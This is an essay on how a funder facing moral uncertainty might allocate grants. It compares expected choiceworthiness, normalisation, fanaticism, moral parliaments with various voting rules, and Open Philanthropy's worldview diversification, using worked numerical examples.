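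Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. Someone using MEC can account for this only in the scores. If the downside-focused view forbids contributing to suffering, it should give survival work a score lower than −5. Adding a penalty to the decision rule as well would count the same consideration twice. MacAskill and colleagues reply similarly to the objection that MEC demands too much personal sacrifice. They think the sacrifice is a reason to have less credence in demanding moral views, and that also treating it as an objection to MEC would count it twice. This reply is less effective against someone who worries about imposing a risk of harm without knowing which view is right. No single view's score can express that worry, because each view is scored as if it were true.

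A slightly greater harm would change the decision. If survival work scored −6 on the downside-focused view, it would tie with broadly accepted work at 3.6, and any lower score would make it lose. The decision also depends on the funder's credences. With a credence of p in the upside-focused view, survival work scores 15p − 5 and broadly accepted work scores p + 3. Survival work therefore wins when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Broadly accepted work wins when p is between 1/3 and 4/7, and suffering-prevention work wins when p is below 1/3.

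If the funder's credence slipped from 60% to 55%, she should therefore move her entire budget. By MEC's standard, a mistake near the tipping point matters little, because the two options have almost the same expected choiceworthiness. At 55%, for example, choosing survival work instead of broadly accepted work loses 0.3 points of expected choiceworthiness. But a small change in credence can shift the outcome by 6 points on one view and 8 on the other, which anyone planning several years of grants would find awkward.

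### Comparing value across moral views

So far, a point has been worth the same on both views. If a point on the downside-focused view is instead worth k points on the upside-focused view, the expected choiceworthiness is 6 − 2k for survival work, 2.4 + 1.2k for broadly accepted work, and 2k for suffering-prevention work.

| k | Survival work | Broadly accepted work | Suffering-prevention work |
|---|---|---|---|
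| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 4 | −2 | 7.2 | 8 |

Survival work has the highest expected choiceworthiness if k is below 1.125, broadly accepted work does if k is between 1.125 and 3, and suffering-prevention work does if k is above 3. So the funder could be certain of her credences and of every score within each view and still not know which work to fund.

Some philosophers, including John Broome and Edward Gracely, deny that there is any correct value of k. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, illustrate the problem with two possible populations. One has 4 people with an average well-being of 50, and the other has 16 people with an average of 25. The second is better by 200 on the Total View, which adds up everyone's well-being, and worse by 25 on the Average View. A person with half her credence in each view who simply adds these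 numbers will prefer the larger population. But if well-being on the Average View were measured in units a million times smaller, that view would still rank every option the same way, and she would prefer the smaller population. If nothing fixes the size of the units, MEC cannot give an answer.

One solution is to find something the views agree about. The Total View and present-people views agree that a living person's well-being matters, so we can give a unit of it the same value on both. Greaves and Ord call this the content-based approach. The approach works less well for the funder's two views, because they have more than one thing in common.

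The future described earlier has 99 very happy beings for every one who suffers greatly. A view that weights happiness and suffering equally gives each group of 100 a value of 99 − 1 = 98. A second view gives suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness. If the two views agree about the value of happiness, the second gives the group a value of 99 − 1,000 = −901. Under MEC, someone with more than about 10% credence in the second view should then judge the future bad overall. If the views agree instead about the badness of suffering, the second gives the group a value of 0.099 − 1 = −0.901, and the same person should judge the future good overall unless their credence in that view is above about 99%. Both ways of matching the units seem natural, but they put the second view's values on scales that differ by a factor of 1,000.

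MacAskill and colleagues think that there is a scale of choiceworthiness independent of any particular moral view. "Utilitarianism" then covers infinitely many theories that rank options identically but differ about how much is at stake. The funder should divide her credence in a view like this among its versions, and her reasons for taking the view seriously can guide her. They describe someone who gives extra weight to her own family's welfare and is then persuaded that everyone counts equally. She could give strangers the weight she gave her family, or give her family the weight she gave strangers. They think she should raise the weight of strangers if she was persuaded by how arbitrary it is that she is related to some people and not others, but lower the weight of her family if she was attracted by utilitarianism's simplicity.

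The funder could reason in the same way. If she came to take the downside-focused view seriously by reflecting on how terrible torture is, it makes sense to keep the value of happiness fixed and increase the badness of suffering. If she came to it by doubting that creating happy people is valuable, it makes more sense to keep the badness of suffering fixed and reduce the value of happiness. Many people have had both thoughts, so this method often won't give a single value of k.

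She might try averaging over the possible values of k. Suppose she thinks k has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 10. The weighted average is 1.9, which favours broadly accepted work. But she could equally ask how much a point on the upside-focused view is worth on the downside-focused view. The possible answers are then 1 and 0.1, and the weighted average is 0.91. This corresponds to a k of about 1.1, which favours survival work. The same beliefs lead to different recommendations depending on which view's unit she holds fixed. Estimating each view's stakes on a universal scale would remove the ambiguity, but nobody has found a way to measure such a scale.

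Greaves and Ord also mention the possibility that each person must settle on some comparison but can rationally choose among many. MEC would then still rule out inconsistent choices, but if two funders had the same credences and one used a k of 1 and the other a k of 2, it would not determine which of them was funding the wrong project.

### Normalisation

A funder who can't compare views by their content can normalise their scores instead, rescaling each view's scores so that some measure of spread is the same for every view. The aim is to give views with equal credence equal influence on the decision.

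Range normalisation, which Ted Lockhart proposed, makes the difference between the best and worst options the same on every view. In the example, the scores run from 0 to 10 on the upside-focused view and from −5 to 5 on the downside-focused view. Both ranges are 10, so k stays at 1 and survival work has the highest expected choiceworthiness.

Variance normalisation rescales each view's scores so that they have the same variance, the average squared distance from their mean. MacAskill and colleagues favour it for views whose values cannot otherwise be compared. Across the four options, the variance is 16.75 on the upside-focused view and about 14.19 on the downside-focused view. To equalise them, we multiply the downside-focused scores by the square root of 16.75/14.19, which is about 1.09. This is just below the tipping point of 1.125, so survival work still scores highest, with about 3.83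 points to 3.70 for broadly accepted work.

Both methods depend on which options the funder includes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grantmaker who receives an application to study migraine by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. He would never fund it, but it is terrible on a view that gives moral weight to rats. Including it therefore widens that view's spread, and normalisation then shrinks the differences between the other applications on that view. Similarly, suppose our funder receives a proposal that scores −5 on the upside-focused view and 0 on the downside-focused view. She would reject it, since it is no better than doing nothing on either view, but including it extends the upside-focused range to 15, so range normalisation raises k to 1.5. Broadly accepted work then scores 4.2 and survival work 3, so the whole budget moves to broadly accepted work.

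Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other option is better on one view without being worse on another. This would exclude the useless proposal, but not one scoring −10 on the upside-focused view and +6 on the downside-focused view, because nothing else scores as high on the second view. With that proposal included, the ranges are 20 and 11, k is about 1.8, and broadly accepted work again has the highest expected score, although the new proposal's expected score is negative. The funder could instead normalise over every option that anyone might ever face, but Greaves and Ord note that this set is difficult to define precisely.

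Giving theories equal say also has a drawback. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives the example of someone with equal credence in two views. One is Dudeism, a light-hearted religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which mainly teaches people to take it easy. The other is Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give up a great deal to help the very poor. It seems that she should put far more of her time and money into helping the poor than into leisure, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. But normalisation gives the two views equal influence. Someone who adopted MEC because it takes account of stakes has reason to be unhappy with this result.

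Normalisation is more attractive when a view provides no information about stakes. Suppose someone has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which one person's well-being can never be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. If we fill in the second view's missing comparisons with arbitrary numbers, we could value preventing the headache at a trillion, and preventing it would have the higher expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues show that after variance normalisation, saving the lives is far ahead even with the numbers most favourable to preventing the headache.

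### Fanaticism

Because MEC multiplies credence by stakes, a view that the funder thinks unlikely can decide what she does, and this is often reasonable. Many people reject Singer's argument, but few can be certain that it is wrong, and everyone agrees that giving is permissible. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the slightest doubt is still not enough for MEC to require large donations, because someone who rejects the argument should also have some credence that spending the money on herself or her family is better. The sizes of the two possible mistakes therefore matter. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200, and think it would be wrong to refuse to pay that much even for a 1 in 10 chance of saving a drowning child. On this estimate, keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong, so someone with 10% credence in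 his view should give. They are less sure that she would have to pay for a 1 in 100 chance, so she may be justified in keeping the money if her credence is below 1%.

Fanaticism is letting a tiny probability of enormous value determine a choice. In Baker's simplest case, a person is 99.999% confident in a moderate view on which one option scores 10 and another scores 5. Her remaining 0.001% credence is in a view on which the first option scores 5 and the second scores 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so MEC recommends the second option, even though she is almost certain it is worse.

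Work on extinction may involve stakes of this kind. Greaves and Ord consider a person who divides her credence between the Total View and a present-people view. In their example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. They model extinction as the absence of later generations, so it harms no one now alive. On the Total View, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10,000 generations is worth a tenth of a generation's well-being, while the sacrifice gives up a thousandth. The net gain on the Total View is therefore 99 times the loss on the present-people view, and MEC recommends the sacrifice if her credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of her credence in the other view. In a similar calculation for settling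 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million to one.

A larger future raises the stakes on the Total View but not on present-people views. Greaves and Ord show that as the possible future population grows, the Total View eventually outweighs every rival they consider, except closely related views that require a life to reach some minimum quality before adding it counts as good. Another view could avoid being outweighed only if its objection to survival grew without limit as the future got larger. They doubt that any other plausible view has such an objection, but some downside-focused views do. If suffering in 1% of lives outweighs happiness in the other 99%, twice as many lives means twice as much net harm. A larger future then raises the stakes on both of the funder's views, and her decision still depends on her credences and on k. The present-people view, however, loses nearly all its influence,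 and so does its objection to long delays in AI development.

Absolute prohibitions cause a worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a view on which lying is never permissible. If lying scores minus infinity on that view, no number of lives saved can make up for it, however small his credence. But Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is absolutely wrong, so not lying scores minus infinity too. Since either choice could bring infinite good or infinite harm, MEC can't recommend one over the other. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this problem "simply breaks MEC" if it has no solution.

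Their main reply is that infinite values also cause trouble for ordinary decisions, since a person should give some credence to the existence of an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. Whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. They add that Doug might treat the absolutist view as only ranking options, with no fact about how much worse lying is than letting people die. He might also match the two views' units differently. If the two views agree about how bad lying is, instead of how good it is to save a life, then saving ten lives is enormously important on utilitarianism and only breaks ties on absolutism. On their figures, Doug should then lie if he has even one ninety-ninth as much credence in this version of utilitarianism as in absolutism.

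Baker argues that the best-known solutions from decision theory don't carry over to moral uncertainty. One is to put an upper limit on how much value any outcome can have. But a funder who is unsure about ethics can't rule out the views on which value has no limit, and any credence in them brings the problem back. She could instead apply the limit herself, by converting each view's scores into a quantity that levels off at, say, 100. This handles the simplest case correctly, but it also treats stakes of 100,000 and 10,000 as the same. If 100,000 points were at stake on one view and 10,000 on another, she would follow the second whenever she thought it slightly more likely. A third solution is to disregard possibilities known to be false. We may know that a stranger who promises us astronomical rewards for our wallet is lying, but it is much harder to claim that we know every high-stakes moral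 view is false.

A more direct defence is that the choices people actually face are not fanatical. Greaves and Ord compare them to insuring a home, which is sensible even though the chance of a claim is well under 1%. They think an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View or its close relatives, because every known theory of population ethics has serious problems. That is far higher than the minuscule credence someone might have that it is good to set cats on fire for fun. If extreme cases show that expected value goes wrong, they call for a limited correction, and people should still buy insurance. But Greaves and Ord also say that it isn't unreasonable to take their results as a reason to reject MEC.

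The insurance comparison defends the funder in the example well, because her credences are 0.6 and 0.4 and so neither view is a remote possibility. The comparison is less convincing when the stakes are astronomical. If a point on the downside-focused view were worth only a millionth of a point on the upside-focused view, survival work would beat broadly accepted work whenever her credence in the upside-focused view was above about 1.3 in a million. Nobody can estimate credences in moral views that precisely, and the decision would effectively depend on her choice of k.

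One can also accept fanaticism. Baker warns that a consistent believer in MEC would then have to search for the views with the highest stakes, including infinite stakes, and that this search would soon lead to mysticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less sure that fanaticism is a mistake. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids it will sometimes imply that we should not accept a tiny reduction in probability in exchange for an arbitrarily large increase in value. They tentatively prefer a version of MEC to bargaining, but say the most plausible reason to prefer bargaining is that it is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism.

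### Diminishing returns

Many donors feel strongly that they should divide their money when they are morally uncertain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is choosing between projects on poverty and animal welfare and doesn't know how to weigh one against the other. If each project's impact per pound stays the same however much it receives, MEC recommends giving everything to the one with the higher expected choiceworthiness. If the two tie exactly, every division is equally good. Dividing the money is better only if each additional pound achieves less as a project receives more.

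Suppose the funder's projects have such diminishing returns, and the good and harm that each one does grow with the square root of the share of the budget it receives. A quarter of the budget would then achieve half as much as the whole. If she gives a share s to survival work, b to broadly accepted work and p to suffering prevention, the expected choiceworthiness is

4√s + 3.6√b + 2√p.

At the best division, the last pound spent on each project adds the same amount, since otherwise she could increase the total by moving a pound from one project to another. This requires √s, √b and √p to be in the ratio 4 : 3.6 : 2, so the shares are in the ratio 16 : 12.96 : 4. Survival work gets about 49% of the budget, broadly accepted work 39% and suffering prevention 12%. The total is about 5.7, compared with 4 if she spends everything on survival work. This division is worth about 9.5 on the upside-focused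 view and 0.1 on the downside-focused view, so it is better than doing nothing on both views, but only slightly better on the second.

Even a funder who was certain of the upside-focused view would give about 86% to survival work and 14% to broadly accepted work. A morally uncertain funder would change these shares and give some of the money to suffering prevention.

The shares also depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If value grew with spending to the power of 0.9, which is close to linear, survival work would get about 74%, broadly accepted work 26% and suffering prevention less than 0.1%. A small donor therefore has almost no reason under MEC to split her grant. She may still have reason to fund something other than survival work, because other people's grants also use up the best opportunities. If those grants have reduced the effects of additional survival work, good and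 bad, by more than 10%, its score falls below 3.6 and her whole grant should go to broadly accepted work.

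## What does a moral parliament recommend when its delegates vote?

In a moral parliament, a view's influence depends only on the funder's credence in it. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, she can imagine 60 delegates who care only about the upside-focused scores and 40 who care only about the downside-focused ones. Each delegate compares the options on a single view's scale, so, unlike with MEC, the funder doesn't need k, the exchange rate between the two views. But she does need to know which of many possible procedures the delegates use to reach a decision.

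### From Bostrom's sketch to a procedure

According to Newberry and Ord, Nick Bostrom first suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom described it briefly in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, with the example of someone who has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. The utilitarian delegates concede most issues in exchange for getting their way on the few they think matter most. The person might therefore donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live completely selfishly. Bostrom liked that this avoids the extremism of following one's favourite theory but still leaves room for unusual and ambitious projects.

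He also called the model a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly right. In a later comment, he said he had no rule for setting the parliament's agenda, and he wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but couldn't fully specify what that meant. Members of the online forum LessWrong tried to fill the gaps in 2014, in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, but didn't settle on a formal version. Greaves likewise complains, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, that the model is underspecified until someone chooses a bargaining or voting procedure. When richard_ngo (2019) looked for a fuller treatment, in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, people still cited the blog post most. Newberry and Ord's 2021 report set the idea out at length and recommended a way of voting.

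### Voting as if by lottery

Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, combined with a trick that Bostrom had already described in 2009. It works as follows.

1. Each delegate has one vote on each motion.
2. Before voting, the delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
3. They vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, and that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes.
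4. No lottery takes place. The option with the most votes wins.

The third step gives the delegates a reason to compromise. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. In a lottery, five delegates can create a 5% chance of something everyone else hates, so even a large majority has reason to offer them a better alternative. The fourth step spares the funder the risk that a real lottery might select an option nearly all the delegates reject. Real legislators would soon notice the deception, but the funder can stipulate that her imaginary delegates don't.

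*Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* defends keeping the lottery. In its "sortition model", someone with 20% credence in Kantianism follows it in a randomly selected 20% of cases. Our funder would then have a 40% chance of spending her whole budget on suffering-prevention work and a 60% chance of spending it on survival work. She would never choose broadly accepted work, because it isn't the favourite on either view.

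Newberry and Ord apply their procedure to Kira's choice between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, with 100 delegates divided according to her credences. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the curry. Newberry and Ord think the curry would most plausibly win. But the 70 delegates for human and vertebrate welfare prefer linguine to curry, and the ten who object to eating clams have little to offer them in return for supporting the curry. Without a theory of how delegates bargain, it is hard to say which dish Kira should order.

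The pretended lottery can also backfire, because delegates who believe in it don't mind splitting their votes. Suppose the 60 upside-focused delegates form three groups of 20, and each group slightly prefers a different survival project. They see little harm in voting separately, since they think there is still a 60% chance that one of the survival projects will win. But if nobody makes a deal, suffering-prevention work wins with 40 votes, and the funder spends everything on a project that she is 60% confident achieves nothing. That project would lose a head-to-head vote against any of the others by 60 to 40.

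This resembles the counting problem that undermined My Favourite Theory. Newberry and Ord say that a parliament avoids it, since 90 utilitarian delegates have the same power as ten groups of nine. That is true if all ten groups want the same option, but not if their favourites differ slightly. One participant in *Polymath-style attack* suggested having the delegates vote on only two options at a time, or letting them approve as many options as they like.

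### How the 60 and the 40 would vote

Suppose first that the delegates vote honestly, without negotiating, and that the whole budget must go to one project. The table shows the result under several voting rules.

| Voting rule | Survival work | Broadly accepted work | Suffering-prevention work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | **60** | 0 | 40 |
| Borda, with the three projects as options | **120** | 100 | 80 |
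| Borda, with doing nothing as a fourth option | 180 | **200** | 120 |
| Approval of anything better than doing nothing | 60 | **100** | 40 |
| Approval of anything at least 80% as good as a delegate's favourite | **60** | 0 | 40 |

Under plurality voting, each delegate votes for one option, and survival work wins. Rethink Priorities notes that when every view favours a different option, plurality gives the same result as My Favourite Theory. When a group of voting experts voted on voting methods, none of them supported plurality.

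A Borda count uses the delegates' full rankings. *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* explains that an option's score on each view is the number of options ranked below it, and that these scores are then weighted by credence. With 60 and 40 delegates, survival work gets two points from each upside-focused delegate and none from the others, for a total of 120. Broadly accepted work comes second on both views and gets one point from each delegate, for a total of 100. MacAskill recommends the method for views that only rank options, because it needs no information about how much better one option is than another.

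For the same reason, a Borda count is sensitive to which options are on the ballot. Adding "do nothing" gives broadly accepted work an extra point from each of the 100 delegates, because they all prefer it to doing nothing. Survival work gains only 60 points, because the downside-focused delegates would rather do nothing than fund it. Broadly accepted work now wins by 200 to 180, even though no delegate has changed their opinion of either project and the new option comes last with 40 points.

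Tarsney (2019) argues in *Normative uncertainty and social choice* that a Condorcet-type rule has several advantages over Borda. Condorcet methods compare options two at a time and choose any option that beats every other. The funder's 60 upside-focused delegates win every comparison, so survival work would get the money with or without the fourth option, but the other 40 delegates would have no influence.

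Approval voting can give a very different result. If delegates approve every option they consider better than doing nothing, all 100 approve of broadly accepted work. Of the rules considered so far, this one best fits the idea of a broadly accepted option. Rethink Priorities points out that it can also favour a weak consensus. An option that 50% of delegates find merely acceptable beats one that 45% consider by far the best.

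The result also depends on how high the delegates set the bar for approval. In Rethink Priorities' software, delegates by default approve only options that give them at least 80% of the value of their ideal outcome. Broadly accepted work achieves 40% of the best possible score on the upside-focused view and 60% on the downside-focused view, so it gets no votes and survival work wins. Broadly accepted work gets the upside-focused delegates' approval, and so wins unanimously, only if the threshold is 40% or lower. If the funder can divide her budget, the lenient standard no longer gives a single answer, because all 100 delegates would approve any division between survival work and broadly accepted work that gives survival work less than 37.5%. Each of these divisions is better than doing nothing on both views.

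None of these results would change if we multiplied every downside-focused score by a million, so a view can't gain power just because it puts enormous value at stake. That is a large part of the parliament's appeal to people who worry about fanaticism. But the results would also stay the same if survival work scored −500 on the downside-focused view instead of −5, a difference most people would want to affect the decision.

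Negotiation lets the delegates take account of how strongly they feel. Under proportional chances voting, they expect a 60% chance of survival work and a 40% chance of suffering-prevention work if they fail to reach a deal. This lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the upside-focused delegates and 0.6 × −5 + 0.4 × 5 = −1 to the downside-focused ones. Broadly accepted work is worth 4 to the upside-focused delegates and 3 to the downside-focused ones. The downside-focused minority would agree to put the whole budget into it, but the upside-focused majority would refuse because it expects more from the lottery.

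Both groups could do better than the lottery by agreeing on a mixture. If 40% of the budget went to survival work and 60% to broadly accepted work, the result would be worth 6.4 on the upside-focused view and −0.2 on the downside-focused view. The downside-focused delegates would vote for this even though they consider it slightly worse than doing nothing, because they value the alternative at −1. A compromise can therefore win every delegate's vote without being a broadly accepted option. Other mixtures would also satisfy both groups, and choosing among them requires a theory of bargaining. If the delegates failed to agree, the majority's 60 votes would give the whole budget to survival work.

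In this example, a compromise can take the whole budget only if both groups prefer it to the lottery. On each view, the other side's favourite is the worst of the three projects, so the lottery's expected value for a group with 60% of the votes is 60% of the way from its worst project to its best. Broadly accepted work is 40% of the way up on the upside-focused view and 80% on the downside-focused view, so both groups prefer it to the lottery only if the upside-focused view has between 20% and 40% of the delegates. With k at 1, MEC selects broadly accepted work when the funder's credence in the upside-focused view is between 33% and 57%. At equal credences, MEC would put everything into broadly accepted work, while the upside-focused half of the parliament would insist on a mixture that included survival work.

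Blackmail could change these results. Suppose a proposal were worth −10 on the upside-focused view and 0 on the downside-focused view. The 40 downside-focused delegates could threaten to vote for it. The upside-focused delegates would then expect only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × −10 = 2 from the lottery, so they would agree to put the whole budget into broadly accepted work. Carrying out the threat would also lower the minority's own expectation from −1 to −3, so it would make the threat only to extract a concession. Bostrom presumably wanted to rule out this sort of threat. But a delegate who sincerely favoured the proposal would be entitled to vote for it, so a ban on blackmail has to distinguish votes by the reasons behind them.

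### Does MEC neglect compromises?

Newberry and Ord claim that a parliament captures our intuitions about compromise better than MEC does. They ask us to imagine two moral views and two extreme options, each excellent on one view and barely tolerable on the other. Many people would prefer an option in between that is reasonably good on both.

MEC treats all the points on a straight line as equally good, and the line's slope depends on the person's credences and the exchange rate between the views. To find what MEC recommends, we can start with the line beyond all the options, where both scores are high, and slide it towards the low scores until it touches an option. It usually touches one of the two extremes first. MEC never selects a compromise that lies below the line joining the extremes, whatever the credences and exchange rate. It selects a compromise above that line only for a limited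 range of slopes.

In the funder's example, the line from survival work to suffering-prevention work passes through the point that scores 4 on the upside-focused view and 1 on the downside-focused view. Broadly accepted work, at 4 and 3, is above the line, and MEC selects it for credences from 33% to 57%, which is not an especially narrow range. If it still scored 4 on the upside-focused view but less than 1 on the downside-focused view, MEC could never select it. But if the funder can divide her budget, she would have no reason to want it, because she could get 4 and 1 by splitting the money between the other two projects. The argument is stronger for choices that can't be divided, such as which career to pursue.

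Greaves also concludes that the ability to hedge doesn't count in favour of the bargaining model she examines. When returns are linear, MEC never requires donors to split their money between causes. Donors who do split it seem to be hedging against moral error, but people are just as inclined to hedge when they are unsure only about the facts. A procedure that allows hedging between moral views but not between factual possibilities therefore doesn't explain the intuition that was supposed to support it.

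Newberry and Ord also suggest that a parliament may be easier to use than MEC, even if MEC is the better theory. This is plausible for someone who knows only roughly what each view favours and doesn't know how to compare their units. The funder in the example has a complete table of scores, so she can calculate the average in one line of arithmetic but would find it hard to predict the negotiation.

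### Majorities that go in circles

A parliament with three or more views can reach inconsistent verdicts. Suppose the funder has equal credence in three views, which rank three options as follows.

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Best | Worst | Second |
| Option B | Second | Best | Worst |
| Option C | Worst | Second | Best |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The parliament's preferences therefore form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. Negotiation doesn't help when the parliament is choosing between only two options, because the delegates have nothing to trade.

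Such a cycle could cost the funder money. Suppose she plans to fund A and can switch to C for a small fee. Two-thirds of the delegates favour switching. Two-thirds also favour switching from C to B, and later from B back to A, each time for another small fee. She ends up funding A as she first planned, but has paid three fees, which is worse on all three views. A cycle can't arise when two views have 60 and 40 delegates, because the larger group wins every vote and its ranking is consistent. But it could arise if she added the present-people view and no view had a majority.

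Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that majority voting is not the only method with this problem. The Borda count, My Favourite Option and maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) with variance normalisation can each lead a person through a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every view she has any credence in. Gustafsson attributes the problem to approaches that avoid intertheoretic comparisons, but avoiding them is one of the main reasons to use a parliament.

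A parliament that makes a single decision between two options ignores stakes, as My Favourite Theory does. One participant in *Polymath-style attack* proposed adding dummy bills that would never take effect, to give the delegates who cared most something to trade for votes on the real decision, but admitted this was ugly.

Newberry and Ord accept that intransitivity is "a major theoretical defect". It would disappear if the delegates voted once on everything the person will ever do, but nobody could work out the result of such a vote, and bundling a few decisions together only reduces the problem. Their main reply is that intransitivity is almost unavoidable for an approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's proof, which concerns factual uncertainty, that every approach is either reckless about tiny chances of enormous value, too timid about them, or intransitive. The proof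 shows that MEC's defenders have a problem too, but not that intransitivity is the least bad of the three options, and Newberry and Ord suggest exploring the timid one.

### No agreed way to vote

Much of MEC's credibility comes from the standard theory of choice under factual uncertainty. Political theory provides no comparable support for a moral parliament. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and Newberry and Ord acknowledge that specifying the ideal moral parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

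Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem explains part of the difficulty, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies it to voting among moral theories. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, any non-random method of combining rankings makes one voter a dictator if it always meets two attractive conditions. The first is that if every voter prefers X to Y, the group does too. The second is that the group's preference between X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two. The Borda count avoids dictatorship by violating the second condition, so adding "do nothing" to the ballot could change which project the funder supports. Choosing at random avoids Arrow's result but has other serious problems.

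Another solution is to have delegates score the options instead of ranking them. Newberry and Ord observe that MEC amounts to a parliament of this kind, in which the option with the highest total score wins and nobody may bargain or vote tactically. But adding up the scores requires a common scale, which brings back the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Newberry and Ord also describe the other procedures in parliamentary terms. My Favourite Theory gives all the power to the largest party, and My Favourite Option is a form of approval voting without deals. They grant that a critic could conclude from this that the idea of a parliament adds little, but they think it makes the procedures easier to compare.

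Some defects of real voting systems don't matter here. Human voters can gain by misreporting what they want, but moral theories aren't agents and can't misreport their rankings. As Rethink Priorities notes, quoting MacAskill, a person who misrepresented a theory's ranking would be deceiving only herself. Newberry and Ord describe the lack of an agreed voting rule as a challenge to overcome and not "a knock-out blow". That is a fair defence of the research programme, but it is less help to a funder who has to make grants this year. Until she settles on a voting rule, she can't say whether her parliament would give survival work the whole budget, none of it, or a negotiated share.

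## Should each moral view get its own share of the budget?

A funder who can't find a fair way for her delegates to vote could instead give each moral view its own share of the money, an approach called worldview diversification. She would spend the upside-focused share on whatever does the most good according to that view, without having to compare its results with those of the other share. One of the largest funders of AI safety work has divided its money in roughly this way for a decade.

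### Open Philanthropy's reasons

That funder is Open Philanthropy, which advises the donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Holden Karnofsky set out its approach in a 2016 essay, where he defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview can combine a moral claim, such as that chickens matter, with factual claims and opinions about method, such as how far to trust speculative calculations. Diversification means putting significant resources behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible. Karnofsky doesn't say how large the shares should be.

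Karnofsky begins with the case against giving each moral view its own share. By his estimates, the best global health charities save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns to free hens from cages do the equivalent of adding a year to a hen's life for about one cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters a hundredth as much, they do 100 times as much good, and if it doesn't matter at all, they do none. The two would do about equal good only if the value of a hen's year fell within a very narrow range. So one worldview is probably a far better guide than the others, and a funder who wants to do the most good in expectation should find it and back nothing else. Investors diversify because they fear ruin, but a foundation suffers no special penalty if it accomplishes nothing, and Karnofsky says Open Philanthropy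 aims to be neutral about this kind of risk.

His main reply is that returns diminish sharply for a funder of this size. He guesses that in fields like AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the others, an even split does 14 units. Putting the whole budget into the best one does only twice 5, or 10 units.

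This supports spreading the money, but not evenly. If returns followed the same curve throughout, the ideal division would give about 53% to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. A worldview a hundred times as good as its rivals would get almost 99%. Karnofsky accepts that the argument works only for worldviews of roughly similar expected value, and he thinks the plausible ones meet that condition. He also doubts that good done under different worldviews can always be measured in the same units. When it can't, nobody can say that one worldview is five times as good as another.

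His second argument avoids comparing units. Ten people with different values, meeting before any of them knows who will become rich, could agree that whoever does will give to all ten causes. On the same assumption about returns, keeping the agreement would mean the rich person did 1 unit of good for her own favourite cause instead of 2. But when they make the agreement, it guarantees each person 1 unit for her cause, while without it she would have a one in ten chance of 2, an expected 0.2. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings.

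The agreement loses much of its appeal if returns don't diminish, because each person could then expect the same amount of good for her cause whether or not they all promised to share. The agreement is also more appealing if the causes don't damage one another, since someone who feared that space settlement would spread suffering would hesitate to promise money for it.

Karnofsky also gives practical reasons to diversify. Staff who know several fields can move money quickly if the organisation changes its mind, and they can advise donors with different values. These reasons apply more to an institution than to a person. He doesn't recommend diversification to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

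### How the money is divided in practice

By 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. The main worldviews behind these buckets were a long-termist one, a near-termist one that counted only humans, and a near-termist one that also counted animals. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its capital for long-termist buckets and about 10% for straightforward charity, meaning help for people in need that doesn't depend on speculative claims.

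A worldview's share was to depend partly on credence, but it would also get more if more value was at stake on it or if it offered unusually good opportunities. The staff called an equal split between two worldviews "blunt and unprincipled", though they thought it would ease many of the problems with using a single common measure.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It says it has no precise formula, and it gives no percentages.

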